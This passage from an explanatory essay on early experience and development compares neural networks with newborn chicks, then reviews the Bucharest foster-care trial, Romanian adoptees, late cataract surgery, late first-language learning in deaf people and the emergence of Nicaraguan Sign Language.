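| Network | Before training | After training with the method that scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60% | 89% |
| 34 layers | 76% | 80% |

The larger network did fairly well even with random parameters because of the bias built into its convolutional design. The smaller one got less help from this bias at the start and learned much more. The networks had another advantage over the chicks. To score them, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart, using labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. When they used labelled pictures from only one range, the scores were lower but still above chance.

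*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes reinforcement learning agents that lived in the same virtual chambers and, like chicks, had to decide where to go. They developed a basic form of imprinting but were much worse than the chicks at recognising the object. Agents with identical network designs also behaved very differently from one another, whereas most of the chicks learned to recognise the object from any angle. So one object can provide enough information to learn from, but the chicks' starting system lets them use that information far more reliably than these agents did.

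### Foster care in Bucharest

Researchers can't ethically deprive children to study the effects, but many children in Romanian institutions were already deprived. They had food and shelter, but each caregiver looked after many children. The children ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed schedule, and got little conversation or individual attention. Earlier studies had compared such children with others who had left institutions for families, but the families may have tended to choose healthier or more able children.

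The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care at random, drawing numbers from a hat. The researchers selected 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions, excluding those with serious medical conditions. They placed 68 in foster care, and the other 68 received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited, trained and paid 56 foster families. They also tested children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

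| Age at test | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ years | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 4½ years | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

The first row gives scores on a test of infant development and the others give IQ, with the average child expected to score about 100. The researchers used a children's test at age 18 because some participants had scored very low on earlier tests. Because the tests differ, the rows are not directly comparable, and the lower scores at 18 don't mean that anyone's ability declined.

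In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report that, at 18, the children assigned to foster care scored 9 IQ points higher than those assigned to usual care. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that foster care caused the gain. The 9-point difference probably understates the effect of leaving an institution, because the researchers compared the children by their original groups even if they later moved, and by 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had been placed with families.

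Foster care didn't close the gap with other children. People who had ever lived in an institution scored about 26 points lower than those who never had. Some of this difference may have existed before the children entered the institutions, since they weighed almost 600 grams less at birth on average.

Children who moved to a foster family earlier did better at first. At 3½ years, those placed before they were 18 months old scored 94, those placed between 18 and 24 months scored 89, and those placed later scored about 80. This could mean that the first two years are a sensitive period, but each age group had only 9 to 22 children, and those placed earlier had also spent longer in foster care when tested. In a comparison of children after similar lengths of foster care, the early group still scored higher, 90 to 83, but that difference could be due to chance.

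*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined more than 7,000 measurements from nearly 20 years. The benefit of foster care stayed about the same as the children grew up, but the benefit of earlier placement, on a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, shrank until it was no longer clear at age 16. On IQ alone, Humphreys and colleagues still found a weak link at 18, when each month of delay was associated with a score about 0.8 points lower. The project is therefore much stronger evidence that family care has lasting benefits than that it must begin by a certain age. All the foster children were placed with families before they were three, so the results don't cover children who wait longer.

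By adolescence, the children who had stayed with their first foster family were doing better than those who had moved. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two original groups, because children with more difficulties may have been more likely to move. Humphreys and colleagues also found that the quality of care a child received in early childhood accounted statistically for about half of foster care's effect on IQ. The programme encouraged foster parents to commit themselves to the child and was not designed to raise IQ.

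The effects extended to everyday life. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* (Humphreys, Miron and colleagues, 2018) found that 56% of the foster group were functioning well at 12, compared with 23% of the usual-care group. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that when they were nearly 19, the foster group had the practical and social skills of an average 15-year-old, while the usual-care group had those of a 12-year-old.

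### A slower recovery among Romanian adoptees

A study of Romanian children adopted by British families found a much fuller recovery in IQ. The children had entered institutions as young infants, and almost none could leave until the government fell in 1989. *Do natural experiments have an important future* argues that this largely removes the worry that only the healthier children got out. The adopted children arrived in Britain aged two weeks to 43 months, most with severe delays. By age six, those who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like other adopted children.

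Adoptees who had spent longer in Romanian orphanages were more likely to have an IQ below 80 in childhood, but their scores had recovered to 90 or above by early adulthood, according to the University of Southampton's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* (2017). Many still had problems with attention, emotions or relating to other people, although about one in five had never had any mental health problems.

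Nobody knows why these children's IQs recovered and the Bucharest children's did not. The British families were relatively wealthy and the adoptions were permanent, whereas more than half of the Bucharest foster children had left their first foster family by their late teens. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that adoptees who received psychological treatment or special teaching in childhood improved more, both in IQ and in other areas. The researchers didn't assign this help at random, so it may not have caused the improvement. In any case, someone who tested the adoptees only as children could have mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent limit.

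### Children who gain sight late

A baby born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lenses of the eyes, can't see patterns until a surgeon removes the cataracts. The baby may be healthy and well cared for in every other way, so this deprivation is narrower than that of life in an institution.

*An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* summarises the outcomes of cataract surgery in children. In the first three or four months of life, each additional week of delay before surgery permanently reduces how sharply the child will see. Children treated after five months also have lasting difficulties with more complex visual tasks. Children whose cataracts developed later in childhood also went without sight for a time, but only after some normal visual experience. They do better, and in some respects come close to normal vision.

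Many children in poor countries wait far longer for treatment. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* describes a programme in India that finds children with curable blindness, treats them and studies how they learn to see. By 2013 it had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. These children develop new visual skills, which shows that the brain can still learn a good deal about seeing after years of blindness, though not everything.

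Poor vision from birth seems to do much less harm than no vision. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* describes people whose eyes have only rods, the cells that normally work in dim light. They see no colour, and their vision is so blurred that they must be 6 metres away to see what most people can see from 60 to 100 metres. When the pictures and letters were large enough, they could recognise faces and read about as well as people with normal eyes did in dim light. The group was small, but the result suggests that a child's brain needs patterns early in life to learn from, and that these can be very blurred.

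Some researchers think blurred early vision is useful. Newborns see little detail or colour. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) propose that this leads some cells to specialise in large, colourless patterns, which help a person recognise overall shapes. Other cells would then specialise in detail and colour once the eyes can provide them. A child who gains sight through surgery years later has more mature eyes and skips much of the blurred stage, which might explain some of the difficulties that remain.

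Neural networks trained first on blurred, colourless pictures rely more on shape, but the evidence from people is less clear. Children with late-treated cataracts also went without any patterned vision for months or years, which could equally be the cause of their later visual problems. People who see only with rods show that high-level vision can develop despite blur, but not that blur helps.

### Learning a first language late

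About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who can't sign with them in their early years, according to *Language experience in LSF development*. Many of these children first encounter a language they can fully perceive when they start school. Most have had a family and plenty to look at, so their difficulties are better evidence about the effects of missing language than any evidence from children raised in institutions.

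Even after years of practice, late learners often have trouble with grammar. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* found that people who learned American Sign Language late as their first language had difficulties even with the order of words in simple sentences. Grammar seems to suffer more than meaning. For *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing*, researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of three groups as they read German:

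| Group | First language | Response to errors of meaning | Response to errors of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing adults | German from birth | Normal | Normal |
| Deaf adults with early sign language | Sign language from birth, written German at school | Normal | Similar to hearing adults |
| Deaf adults with late sign language | Sign language and written German at school | Normal | Weaker and differently distributed |

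The two deaf groups began to learn German at about the same age, so a late start with German can't explain the difference between them. Learning a sign language in infancy had apparently prepared one group to learn the grammar of written German years later. Having some language early may therefore matter more than which language it is. Similarly, practising on brackets helped language models learn English faster.

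The effects may also reach beyond language. Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, studied many deaf pupils and found that those who had signed from an early age, or had entered a signing school earlier, did better at grammar and reasoning by analogy. Differences between families may explain some of this, because the researchers couldn't choose which children learned to sign early. But the result fits the idea that language helps children acquire other abilities.

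### Newport's "less is more" hypothesis

Adults are better than children at most kinds of learning, but people who start learning a language in childhood usually end up better at it than those who start as adults. Newport attributes this to children's limited memory. A child who retains only small pieces of what people say is more likely to notice the parts that make up words and sentences, while an adult may memorise whole phrases without breaking them into parts.

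Suppose a sign has three parts, such as a handshape, a movement and a location, and describes a situation with three elements. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the parts and seven ways to choose one or more of the elements, so a learner who remembers everything has 7 × 7 = 49 possible ways to match parts with meanings. A learner who retains only two parts and two elements has 3 × 3 = 9. Over many examples, the correct matches keep recurring, and the second learner has fewer wrong ones to rule out.

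Children seem to look for regularities in language. *From Seed to System* describes experiments in which children and adults learned small invented languages with inconsistent rules. The children made the rules more consistent, while the adults generally didn't. The paper also describes a deaf boy whose deaf parents had learned American Sign Language only as adolescents and used its grammar inconsistently. He eventually used the grammar more consistently than they did.

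These observations fit Newport's hypothesis, but they don't show that a small memory is the reason. Elman's networks seemed to support the hypothesis, but Rohde and Plaut later found that limiting a network's memory was unnecessary and often harmful. Children may learn language better because their brains change more easily than adults' brains. Adults' first language may also interfere with learning another, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people who learn a first language late also have trouble, with no earlier language to interfere. Their trouble doesn't prove Newport right either, since they have a larger memory than young children but have also spent years without language.

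### How children built Nicaraguan Sign Language

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other before the 1970s. Most were homesigners, who communicated with hearing relatives through gestures they had invented. This changed after a school opened in Managua. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that the school opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils, became more widely accessible in 1979, and had 251 pupils by 1983. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* gives a figure of more than 400 for 1983, apparently because it includes a vocational school for adolescents.

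These pupils had no existing sign language to learn. They combined and developed their gestures as they talked to each other, and younger children who arrived later learned from them. Researchers call the first pupils the first cohort and the later arrivals the second and third cohorts.

Researchers can follow the growth of the grammar by asking people to describe a movement, such as something rolling down a hill, which has a manner (rolling) and a path (down). *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that hearing people who use gestures usually show both at once. Homesigners in Turkey did so for about half of the events, and showed only the path for about another 35%. Unlike children who learn an established sign language, they rarely used separate gestures for manner and path in sequence. In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues found that later cohorts in Nicaragua were more likely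 than the first to use separate signs in sequence. Separate signs make a language more flexible, because a signer can combine the same sign for "roll" with any path.

*Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that storytelling also changed between the first two cohorts. Both presented equally many points of view and switched easily between them, so they could express the same ideas. But to show whose point of view it was, the first cohort relied more on separate signs, while the second made more use of the space around the signer, as many older sign languages do. The second cohort had developed a grammatical device that was not well established in the signing they learned from.

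Adult homesigners never developed on their own a language comparable to that of the pupils in Managua, although there is no reason to think they were born with less ability. The main difference was that the pupils had other people who used the same signs every day, and later a steady supply of young children who learned and reorganised the language. The comparison is close to an experiment that changes only the environment, and it suggests that a learner with rich innate abilities can create much of what its environment lacks if it has others to create it with.

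Starting with so little nevertheless put the first cohort at a disadvantage. Earlier research had found that its members were late to understand false beliefs, for example that someone who is wrong about where a thing is will look for it in the wrong place. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that adult homesigners lacked this understanding, even though they had watched people interact all their lives. Younger children could learn from and improve the language the first cohort had begun, and they had the advantage of learning it early.
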